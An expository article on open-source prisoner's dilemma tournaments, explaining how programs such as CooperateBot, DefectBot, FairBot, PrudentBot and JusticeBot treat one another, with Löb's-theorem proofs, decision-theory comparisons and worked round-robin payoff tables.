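# CooperateBot and DefectBot as tests in prisoner's dilemma tournaments, and how programs that punish exploiters of CooperateBot fare

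## Programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, and the simple bots that test them

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. Economists, biologists and philosophers use the game to model situations in which private and common interests conflict. In one variant, called open-source game theory, the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they move.

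CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and DefectBot, which defects against everyone, are two of the shortest possible programs and have become the usual test opponents in that variant. Designers of programs for this game mostly agree about how to treat DefectBot but disagree about CooperateBot. A program that defects against CooperateBot gains an extra point at no risk in that game, but it may then meet other programs written to punish it for doing so.

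### The game and its payoffs

In the conventional notation, a player who defects against a cooperator earns T, two cooperators earn R each, two defectors earn P each, and a player who cooperates with a defector earns S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The table below uses T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) does, and gives the row player's payoff first in each cell.

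| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the column player cooperates. The row player then gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the choice is between 1 and 0. Defecting gains a point either way, and game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. As Critch puts it, each player can destroy two units of the other's utility to gain one unit. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player would gain by switching alone. (The numbers have to include everything the players care about. If a defector also loses reputation, the real game is a different one.)

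The argument for defecting assumes that the other player's move stays the same whichever option one chooses. If the moves always match, only the outcomes 2, 2 and 1, 1 can occur, and cooperation gives the better result. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes J. V. Howard's 1988 statement of it. Howard reasoned that two good students given the same sum will reach the same answer, so a player who sees that the other is equally rational and in the same position should expect the other to make the same choice. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Whether similarity between two reasoners is enough to justify cooperation is controversial, and access to source code offers a firmer basis for it.

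### Programs that read each other

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma played once, a player can say "I will cooperate if you will" but can only choose to cooperate or defect. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, made this conditional promise a usable strategy. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Each player submits a program, a computer runs both, and each program's output is its player's move. Because each program can read the other's text before it outputs a move, that move can depend on the opponent's program.

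*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of a program as a move in a larger game built on the original one. X(Y) is the move that program X makes when it receives the source code of program Y. A pair of programs therefore determines the moves X(Y) and Y(X), which determine the payoffs. In the larger game, CooperateBot and DefectBot correspond to the two original moves. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows programs to randomise, suggests counting a program that never halts as defecting, and gives each program access to its own source code. Without that access, a programmer can still write a quine, a program that reproduces its own text.

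Tennenholtz's central definition extends Nash equilibrium to programs. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium, since any replacement for one of them earns at most 1, but two CooperateBots are not, because a player who switches to DefectBot earns 3 instead of 2.

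CliqueBot, named by Barasz and colleagues, compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the texts are identical and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, they cooperate and each earns 2. If one player substitutes any other program, the texts differ, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the substitute earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. The dominance argument requires that a player be able to change its own move and keep the other's cooperation, which is no longer possible. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing it and Tennenholtz with formalising it, and R. Preston McAfee had described an equivalent program in 1984.

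Text comparison can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that some program equilibrium yields any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves, with or without randomising, provided that each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. But Duclaux and colleagues show that if programs learn nothing about each other, pure program equilibria produce only the outcomes of the original game's pure equilibria, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

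CliqueBot checks its opponent's source code but ignores what the code does. Critch points out that if a comment is added to one copy, the other copy will defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Versions written in Python and C++ also defect against each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee specified his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two inventors' programs would have defected against each other. An author could add a list of approved programs, but would have to know in advance which programs would enter. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for this reason. Better designs condition on the opponent's behaviour. FairBot, for instance, cooperates if and only if it can prove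 that its opponent cooperates with it, and other programs run the opponent's code and look at the result.

### Four test opponents

Since the set of possible opponents has no end, designers begin with a few whose behaviour is plain.

DefectBot tests whether a program cooperates with an opponent that always defects. The right reply is to defect, which earns 1 point, because cooperating earns 0. Barasz and colleagues define a broader property, calling a program X unexploitable if there is no program Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. Cooperating with DefectBot proves that a program is exploitable, but defecting against it doesn't prove that a program is unexploitable. For example, a program that defected only against opponents under ten lines long would pass the test, but it would cooperate with a DefectBot padded with blank lines, which would then score 3 points.

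Against CooperateBot a program earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, again with no effect on the opponent's move. The test therefore shows whether a program takes a free gain. Ken Binmore, writing in 1987, thought that rational behaviour should include the capacity to exploit an opponent's bad play, and Barasz and colleagues likewise count a program's cooperation with CooperateBot as waste. Their PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, avoids the waste. The contrary judgement underlies JusticeBot, in the sense of a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. (JustBot, which Barasz and colleagues describe, is a different program: it cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. The name JusticeBot sometimes refers to that program too.)

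Pairing a program with an exact copy of itself tests whether it can cooperate with an opponent that guards against exploitation. A program can earn at most 2 against its copy, and only by cooperating. The test is hard for a program that simulates its opponent, because the copy simulates the program in turn, and the program may never reach an answer.

The random player cooperates with some probability p and ignores its opponent. Its source code reveals p but not which move it will make. Cooperating with it earns 2p points on average, while defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Defecting is therefore better by exactly one point for every p, even if the random player nearly always cooperates. Methods that work well on predictable opponents can go wrong here. For example, a program might run its opponent once and copy the result. Against a fair coin, this trial run doesn't predict the opponent's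 move in the real game, so the program cooperates half the time, meets a defection when it cooperates in one game out of four, and averages 1.5 points, whereas always defecting averages 2. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three best of the 21 entries in a 2013 contest for such programs all ignored the opponent's source code and moved at random.

The responses of three simple programs, with their average payoffs, are these:

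| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against an exact copy | Against a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 1 |
| DefectBot | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | defects, 1 | defects, 2 |
| CliqueBot | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | cooperates, 2 | defects, 2 |

CliqueBot earns the highest possible payoff in every column. It is still a poor choice for a mixed tournament, because none of the four opponents is a different program that cooperates only in return for cooperation. FairBot is such a program. CliqueBot defects against it and earns 1, when mutual cooperation would have earned 2.

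### What the decision theories prescribe

Philosophers have several theories of rational choice, which agree about how to play against CooperateBot and DefectBot but disagree about how to play against a copy of oneself. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes three of them by the question an agent asks before acting. A follower of causal decision theory asks which physical act would cause the best outcome. A follower of evidential decision theory asks which act they would most like to learn they had taken. A follower of functional decision theory, which the paper proposes, asks which output of their decision procedure would cause the best outcome.

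If the agent knows which opponent it faces, all three theories prescribe defection against CooperateBot. Defecting causes a payoff of 3 instead of 2. It is also better news, since the agent's defection is no evidence that CooperateBot will defect. And because CooperateBot does not run the agent's decision procedure, a different output from that procedure would not change CooperateBot's move. The same reasoning prescribes defection against DefectBot, where the payoff is 1 instead of 0.

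Against an exact copy, the causal theorist still defects, reasoning that her choice has no effect on her twin's. The evidential theorist cooperates because her cooperation is evidence that her twin will cooperate too, and mutual cooperation gives her 2 while mutual defection gives her 1. The functional theorist also cooperates, because both players run the same procedure and its output determines both choices. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a functional agent cooperates with its twin but not with an opponent that has a different decision function.

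That paper considers two partly similar agents whose decisions agree 80 per cent of the time. With payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and agreement at rate q whichever move one makes, cooperating earns 2q and defecting earns q + 3(1 − q), so cooperation pays when q is above three quarters. At 80 per cent it pays narrowly, 1.6 against 1.4. It is less clear that an agent using functional decision theory is always entitled to use this calculation. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that the standard version of the theory does not ensure cooperation between two realistic agents whose algorithms are similar but not identical. The underlying problem is that the theory lacks something like a formal account of logical causality, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) observes is needed to say what would follow if a procedure had a different output.

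Program equilibrium does not depend on an unusual decision theory. The causal theorist who defects against her twin is choosing a move. If she were choosing a program to submit against CliqueBot, her program's text would cause CliqueBot's move, so she would submit CliqueBot. The puzzle arises again only for the decision a program makes while running. Critch remarks that such a program outputs its decision to cooperate after the opponent has read its code, which is the event that makes cooperating worthwhile.

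### Scoring a field of programs

Organisers can learn little about a program from a single game, so they usually hold a round robin, in which every entry plays every other entry and the one with the highest total payoff wins. An entry's total depends as much on its opponents as on the entry itself. For example, a tournament might have ten entries, with one DefectBot and nine others that are either CooperateBots or FairBots. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and with other FairBots, and defects against DefectBot.

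| Field | Each CooperateBot | Each FairBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 CooperateBots, 3 FairBots, 1 DefectBot | 16 | 17 | 21 |
| 3 CooperateBots, 6 FairBots, 1 DefectBot | 16 | 17 | 15 |

No program changes between the two rows, and CooperateBot and FairBot keep the same scores, but DefectBot falls from first place to last. Compared with a FairBot, DefectBot scores one point more for every CooperateBot in the field and one point less for every additional FairBot.

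A program that defects against CooperateBot raises its own total by 1 and lowers CooperateBot's by 2. In a small field, that loss can decide the final ranking. A player who cares only about winning may therefore choose moves that a player who cares only about points would avoid.

No program does best against every opponent, as Barasz and colleagues show with a short argument. For any program X, consider an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X earns less against that opponent than another program could. A programmer can write a program to reward or punish any feature of another program's code, so how well a program does always depends on which opponents it meets. Designers can also tailor strategies to a known set of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes strategies for the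 repeated game that researchers trained against a collection of more than 170 opponents, and that then won standard tournaments against that same collection.

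## FairBot and PrudentBot: whether to defect against CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that would cooperate more widely than CliqueBot but never with a defector. Their programs look for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates with CooperateBot. The team considered this a flaw and designed PrudentBot to fix it, but others have defended FairBot's behaviour as fair play.

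### How FairBot decides

FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent X cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms are enough because logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, which makes "X cooperates with FairBot" a statement of arithmetic.

Some notation keeps the argument short. PA ⊢ φ means that a PA proof of the sentence φ exists. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that expresses the same fact inside PA, roughly "some number encodes a PA proof of φ". As Levine explains, □φ can appear as a step in a PA proof, whereas PA ⊢ φ is a remark about PA from outside. If X(Y) now stands for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and FB for FairBot, then FairBot's rule is

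FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates too, so no opponent can exploit it, provided that PA proves only true statements. For instance, PA proves that DefectBot defects. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot's search fails and FairBot defects.

Against a copy of itself the rule looks circular. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. Mutual cooperation would fit that description and so, at first sight, would mutual defection. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that the two programs cooperate, using a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955:

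If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA proves that a sentence is true if it has a proof in PA, then PA proves the sentence itself. So PA proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it also proves, even though anyone who trusts PA believes the implication for every φ. When φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the implication is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

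The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence L, defined as "if L has a proof, then φ". If L has a proof, then □L does too, because PA can verify any particular proof, and combining the two gives a proof of φ. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □L → □φ. Together with the hypothesis □φ → φ, this gives □L → φ, which is L. So PA proves L, and therefore □L, and φ follows.

To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

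1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is FairBot's rule, written out for each program.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If both sentences have proofs, both programs cooperate.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone with a proof of a joint statement can extract a proof of each part.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B. Line 4 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "both cooperate", so Löb's theorem gives φ.

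Both programs cooperate because each one's search finds a proof that they both cooperate. The argument doesn't require the programs to have the same source code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. FairBots that use different proof systems cooperate too, as long as those systems share enough arithmetic for the five-line argument to work.

The corresponding argument for mutual defection fails at line 4. A FairBot defects only when it finds no proof of cooperation. To get from "there is a proof that both defect" to "both defect", PA would have to prove that there is no proof of cooperation as well. That requires the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove.

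In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch later proved this kind of cooperation using Payor's lemma, a result related to Löb's theorem. His proof takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that begins by proving Löb's theorem. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised proofs that such programs cooperate in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check each step.

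### The point that FairBot gives up

Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it and earns 2 points instead of the 3 it would get by defecting. Critch shows that the same happens with a FairBot that searches only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is long enough to include this very short proof. FairBot's move depends only on whether the opponent's cooperation is provable, not on whether the opponent would cooperate even if FairBot defected.

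An obvious repair is to check first whether the opponent can be exploited. A reader of the online announcement by Barasz and colleagues proposed a program that searches for a proof that it defects while its opponent cooperates. If it finds one, it defects; otherwise it behaves like FairBot. This program and FairBot defect against each other. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the program will cooperate, which requires proving that the program's first search finds nothing. PA cannot prove that any search through PA proofs finds nothing, because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything and every search would succeed.

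Masquerade, an earlier program by one of the authors, had also failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. Two of the authors then wrote software that calculates how any two reasonably simple programs of this logical kind play each other, and the group used it to find PrudentBot.

### How PrudentBot decides

PrudentBot cooperates only with an opponent that passes two checks. The cooperation check is the same as FairBot's: PA must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The DefectBot check requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and here PrudentBot searches in a stronger system, PA+1, which has all the axioms of PA and one more, that PA is consistent. (PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on upwards.) If □₁ stands for provability in PA+1, the rule is

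PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □₁¬X(DB).

CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's cooperation check, since PA proves that it cooperates with everyone. But because it also cooperates with DefectBot, PA+1, if consistent, doesn't prove that it defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore fails the DefectBot check, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 3.

DefectBot fails the cooperation check, just as it does with FairBot. PrudentBot defects and earns 1.

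FairBot defects against DefectBot if PA is consistent, because it would cooperate only if PA proved the falsehood that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and FairBot passes the DefectBot check. PA can verify that PA+1 proves this, so PA also proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot's rule is the same with the names exchanged. These are the two implications in line 1 of the earlier proof, so mutual cooperation again follows by Löb's theorem.

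A copy of PrudentBot passes the DefectBot check because PA+1 proves that DefectBot fails PrudentBot's cooperation check. Each copy then only has to pass the other's cooperation check, and the same five-line argument shows that they both cooperate.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates, 2 | defects, 1 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 |
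| PrudentBot | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 |

If PrudentBot ran both checks in PA, it would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself. Proving that the copy defects against DefectBot requires proving that a certain false statement is not a theorem of PA, and PA cannot prove this. The copy would therefore fail the DefectBot check, as would FairBot.

The choice of proof system also limits which programs PrudentBot can cooperate with. A FairBot that searches in PA+1 defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires PA+2, so the standard PrudentBot does not find the proof and defects, where an ordinary FairBot would have cooperated. For the same reason, the standard PrudentBot defects against a PrudentBot that uses PA+1 and PA+2 for its two checks. In the discussion under the announcement, Barasz and colleagues suggest keeping PA for the cooperation check and using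 a much stronger system for the DefectBot check. For example, a version that uses PA and PA+100 cooperates with both the standard PrudentBot and a version that uses PA+99 and PA+1000.

PrudentBot also sometimes cooperates when it could earn more by defecting. For example, it cooperates with a program that defects if its opponent's text matches DefectBot's and cooperates otherwise. That program passes both of PrudentBot's checks, so PrudentBot earns 2 by cooperating, although it could have earned 3 by defecting. The authors acknowledge that PrudentBot misses some gains like this, but expect it to happen only against complicated programs that nobody would realistically submit. This program takes only a few lines, though a programmer would have little reason to write it.

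### Why PrudentBot has to consult a third program

When PrudentBot plays FairBot, its move depends on how FairBot would treat DefectBot, which is not in the game. Barasz and colleagues found this clumsy and asked whether a cleverer rule could work without referring to DefectBot. Their Theorem 4.10 rules that out for a large class of programs.

The class consists of modal agents, whose moves depend only on which sentences about the opponent are provable. Those sentences may concern the opponent's play against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. An agent with an empty list, such as FairBot, has rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its list contains DefectBot. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it reacts to the opponent's source code and not only to its behaviour.

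According to the theorem, any modal agent of rank 0 that provably cooperates with FairBot also provably cooperates with CooperateBot. Let X be a modal agent of rank 0. Its move depends only on the sentence "the opponent cooperates with X" and on what is provable about it. When X plays CooperateBot, PA proves that sentence. Now suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot searches for exactly this proof, and PA can verify that it exists, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. The sentence is therefore provable in both matches, so X makes the same move in both and cooperates with CooperateBot as it does with FairBot.

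FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it, so it must defect against every rank-0 agent that defects against CooperateBot. The author of a rank-0 agent therefore has to choose which of the two opponents to do well against. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent gains one point by exploiting a CooperateBot instead of cooperating with it, and loses one point when it and a FairBot both defect instead of cooperating. PrudentBot does well against both opponents because, although both cooperate with it, it can distinguish them by how they behave towards DefectBot.

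### Later attempts to do without DefectBot

Several people have proposed programs that defect against CooperateBot without consulting DefectBot. One reader of the 2013 announcement suggested a program that defects if it can prove a contradiction, and otherwise cooperates if it can prove that its move will match its opponent's. It is unexploitable, cooperates with an exact copy and defects against CooperateBot, but it has rank 0, so FairBot defects against it. The reader answered that the problem might lie with FairBot. If FairBot's proof system were inconsistent, FairBot would prove everything and cooperate with everyone, and defecting against it would be right. On this view, FairBot penalises a program for what it would do if that proof system were inconsistent. The complaint may be fair, but the program earns 1 against FairBot, whereas PrudentBot earns 2.

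*Yet More Modal Combat* describes a program that uses two proof systems, one weak and one strong. The program defects if the weak system proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If only the strong system proves this, the program cooperates, and if neither does, it defects. The idea is that CooperateBot's cooperation is easier to prove than a conditional cooperator's. The design also addresses a worry about PrudentBot, which reasons about how its opponent would play against DefectBot, even though that match is not taking place. A sophisticated opponent might notice that it is facing DefectBot instead of PrudentBot and behave unusually.

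A commenter observed that if the weak system is PA, this program and a PA-based FairBot defect against each other. Even a much weaker system causes trouble, because when a FairBot cooperates, some finite proof led it to do so, and a very weak system can check that proof. With unlimited time, the weak system would therefore prove that FairBot cooperates, and the program would defect. A variant mentioned at the end of the post may avoid this by using one proof system for both searches and giving the first search a much lower limit on proof length. But FairBot must then rule out every short proof before it can show that the program cooperates, so a FairBot with a small search budget will defect.

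Work on Payor's lemma has recently revived the subject. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post of March 2026, presents a FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation implies the opponent's cooperation. CooperateBot always cooperates, so the implication holds trivially and this FairBot cooperates with it. The new rule is equivalent to the old one, as the same author announced in the title of a follow-up that July. In the comments, a reader who thought the comparison with DefectBot arbitrary proposed SharkBot, which follows the new FairBot's rule but also requires that the opponent's defection be a possible consequence of SharkBot's own provable defection. The post's author proposed a new PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove both that its provable cooperation leads the opponent to cooperate and that its provable defection leads the opponent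 to defect.

Both rules depend only on what is provable about the two players, and Barasz and colleagues show that an agent still counts as rank 0 if it also reasons about its own move. Theorem 4.10 therefore applies to both. If SharkBot defects against CooperateBot, FairBot will defect against SharkBot, although its inventor expected the two to cooperate. The post's author found the problem with the new PrudentBot by working through its match against FairBot. The new PrudentBot would need a proof that FairBot defects against a provable defector, and PA cannot prove this without assuming its own consistency. He called the problem apparently fatal and said it gave him some sense of why the original PrudentBot needs PA+1.

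### Arguments for and against exploiting CooperateBot

A program can therefore exploit CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot, but whether its author should want it to exploit CooperateBot is a separate question. In a single game the payoffs favour exploitation, so anyone who defends cooperating with CooperateBot must either argue that the payoffs leave out something of value or point to effects outside that game.

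Binmore begins his case for exploitation by warning players not to assume that their opponents reason as they do. In the passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compares a player who assumes this to a bridge expert who usually loses, then explains that his play was correct and would have won if the others had played correctly. The warning is a good reason to write programs that can tell CooperateBot from FairBot. It adds little on whether those programs should exploit CooperateBot, which is good play only because of the payoffs. Binmore also rejected all cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so someone who fully accepts his view would also object to PrudentBot cooperating with its copy.

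Barasz and colleagues argue mainly from an example. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out. She would rather stay home and avoid infecting her friends. The virus, in a loose sense, also has two options. It can stay mild, or it can mutate and make her ill enough to need a hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a large outbreak. Cold viruses almost never do this. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot. To "cooperate" in return, the patient would have to go out and infect her friends, and nobody thinks she is obliged to.

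The authors call the example facetious but use it to make the serious point that the world does not come divided into agents and everything else. With enough imagination, one can describe almost any natural process as a player that happens to cooperate. In the announcement they add that a program should not make concessions to rocks for not falling on it. This shows that unconditional cooperation does not by itself oblige the other player to cooperate in return. But the example persuades partly because nobody cares about the welfare of a virus. If a person in the virus's place always cooperated, the payoffs could be the same, but many people would hesitate to exploit him.

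The authors answer that such concern belongs in the payoffs. If the patient valued the virus's flourishing about as much as her friends' health, they write, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player values each of the opponent's points at w of its own. Against CooperateBot, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w and defecting 3, so cooperating is better when w is above one half. Against DefectBot, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting 1 + w, so the threshold is again one half. A player who cares that much about every opponent will cooperate with both bots, as the authors' answer implies, and a player who cares less will defect against both. Equal concern for every opponent therefore doesn't explain why a player would cooperate with CooperateBot but defect against DefectBot.

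Equal concern for all opponents therefore never produces FairBot's behaviour, which is to cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot. Anyone who prefers that pattern for its own sake has to think CooperateBot deserves better treatment than DefectBot because of how it acts. Many people hold such a view about other people. It is a moral view about what others deserve, and the game's payoffs neither support nor refute it.

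This thought seems to underlie the defence of FairBot's tolerance as a merit. Barasz and colleagues raise the objection themselves, asking whether it is a feature that FairBot cooperates even with agents that blindly trust it. LaVictoire and colleagues, in a later version of the same work, grant in a footnote that one might call the tolerance "no great fault". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* goes further, saying that a program that cooperates with CooperateBot deserves the name FairBot because it plays fair instead of playing to win. Barasz and colleagues reply that the objection anthropomorphises the opponent, since CooperateBot consists of one instruction and trusts nobody. This reply is convincing about CooperateBot itself, but less so if CooperateBot stands for a trusting person. In any case, FairBot is an odd model of considerateness, since its rule does not distinguish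 a trusting opponent from a cautious one.

FairBot has a practical advantage, whatever one's view of fairness, because its simpler rule is easier for other programs to prove things about. The standard PrudentBot and a PrudentBot one level up defect against each other, whereas FairBots at those two levels cooperate. PrudentBot scores one point less with each partner lost this way, the same amount it gains from each CooperateBot, so the better choice depends on how many of each are in the tournament. Using a stronger system for the DefectBot check, as in the version with PA+100, reduces the loss.

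Another objection is that other players may see how a program treats CooperateBot and respond to it. One commenter on the announcement gave the example of BabyBear, which makes some fixed or arbitrary move, and MamaBear, which cooperates with a program if and only if that program cooperates with BabyBear. If BabyBear is a CooperateBot, MamaBear is a JusticeBot. Against b such BabyBears and m MamaBears, FairBot earns 2b + 2m. PrudentBot earns 3b + m, because it exploits the BabyBears, but it and the MamaBears defect against each other. PrudentBot earns more only if CooperateBots outnumber the programs that punish defection against them.

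Another commenter extended the idea into a series. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level simulates its opponent playing against the level below and copies the opponent's move, so level 1 copies what the opponent does to CooperateBot. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, which defects in return, and the same happens at every higher level. FairBot and every level cooperate with each other. In a field with one program from each of levels 0 to 5, FairBot earns 12 points and PrudentBot 8. This field strongly favors FairBot, because five of the six opponents base their moves, directly or through the levels below, on how a program treats CooperateBot.

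The objection needs some reason to expect more programs that punish the exploitation of CooperateBot than programs that reward it. Showing that such punishers are possible is not enough, because TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, is also possible, and few people would take it as a reason to cooperate with DefectBot. In the discussion of the announcement, the authors' side replied that CooperateBots occur naturally, and that defecting against them is acceptable unless the higher levels of the series are more common. That is the condition that b exceed m. It probably holds for viruses and rocks, which vastly outnumber anything that might punish others for exploiting them. In a tournament, however, people write all the entries, and someone who objects to exploiting CooperateBot can write a MamaBear in a few lines.

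## JusticeBot: defecting against those who defect against CooperateBot

JusticeBot is about the simplest program that punishes the exploitation of CooperateBot. It cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, and defects otherwise. If X(CB) is the move that an opponent X makes against CooperateBot, JusticeBot's rule is

JB(X) = X(CB).

The rules of the 2013 contest for programs with visible source code included JusticeBot as a sample entry, written as one short expression in Scheme, a language that makes it easy to run another program's text. JusticeBot runs the opponent's code on the text of a one-line CooperateBot, then cooperates if the opponent did. It doesn't have to prove anything or know its own source code. A programmer could also write a version that, like FairBot, relies on proofs and cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.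 Both versions make the same moves against every opponent in the tables below.

### A round robin of five programs

JusticeBot's move depends on a trial, the opponent's imaginary game against CooperateBot.

CooperateBot always cooperates, including in the trial, so JusticeBot cooperates with it and each earns 2. DefectBot defects in the trial, so JusticeBot defects and each earns 1.

JusticeBot cooperates with FairBot because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof in PA that JusticeBot will cooperate with it. Such a proof exists because PA can verify that FairBot finds a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, and so cooperates with CooperateBot. JusticeBot and FairBot therefore cooperate with each other, and each earns 2.

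PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so JusticeBot defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. JusticeBot doesn't cooperate, so PA doesn't prove that it does (assuming, as before, that PA proves only truths), and PrudentBot defects too. Each earns 1. JusticeBot would have passed PrudentBot's other check, since it defects against DefectBot, so the two would have cooperated if JusticeBot had ignored how PrudentBot treats CooperateBot.

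Two copies of JusticeBot cooperate with each other. The first copy runs the second against CooperateBot. In that trial, the second copy runs CooperateBot against CooperateBot, finds that it cooperates, and so cooperates too. The first copy therefore cooperates with the second. The calculation stops there, and unlike the result for two FairBots, this one doesn't depend on Löb's theorem.

The table gives each program's payoff in every match, including one against its own copy.

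| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | JusticeBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| JusticeBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

PrudentBot gains a point on FairBot by exploiting CooperateBot and loses that point against JusticeBot. If JusticeBot's author had submitted a second FairBot instead, PrudentBot would have won with 10 points and each FairBot would have scored 9. By submitting JusticeBot, the author denies PrudentBot an outright win but scores one point less than with FairBot.

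### The selective cooperator

A sixth program, the selective cooperator, cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against every other program. JusticeBot therefore cooperates with it, but it defects against JusticeBot.

| Program | Total among the five | Payoff against the selective cooperator | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| DefectBot | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| JusticeBot | 8 | 0 | 8 |
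| FairBot | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| PrudentBot | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Selective cooperator | – | 1 | 9 |

The newcomer earns 2 points from CooperateBot, 3 from JusticeBot and 1 from each of the other four opponents, including its own copy. JusticeBot, which was two points ahead of CooperateBot, is now tied with it.

JusticeBot's flaw is that it tests only how an opponent treats CooperateBot, so an opponent can pass the test and still defect against JusticeBot. FairBot instead requires a proof that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot, so any opponent that passes does cooperate with it.

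A program can exploit the 2013 sample with very little code, because the sample always uses the same CooperateBot. The program can compare its opponent's text with that CooperateBot's one line, cooperate if they match, and defect otherwise. It can still pass the trial even though it defects against a CooperateBot written differently.

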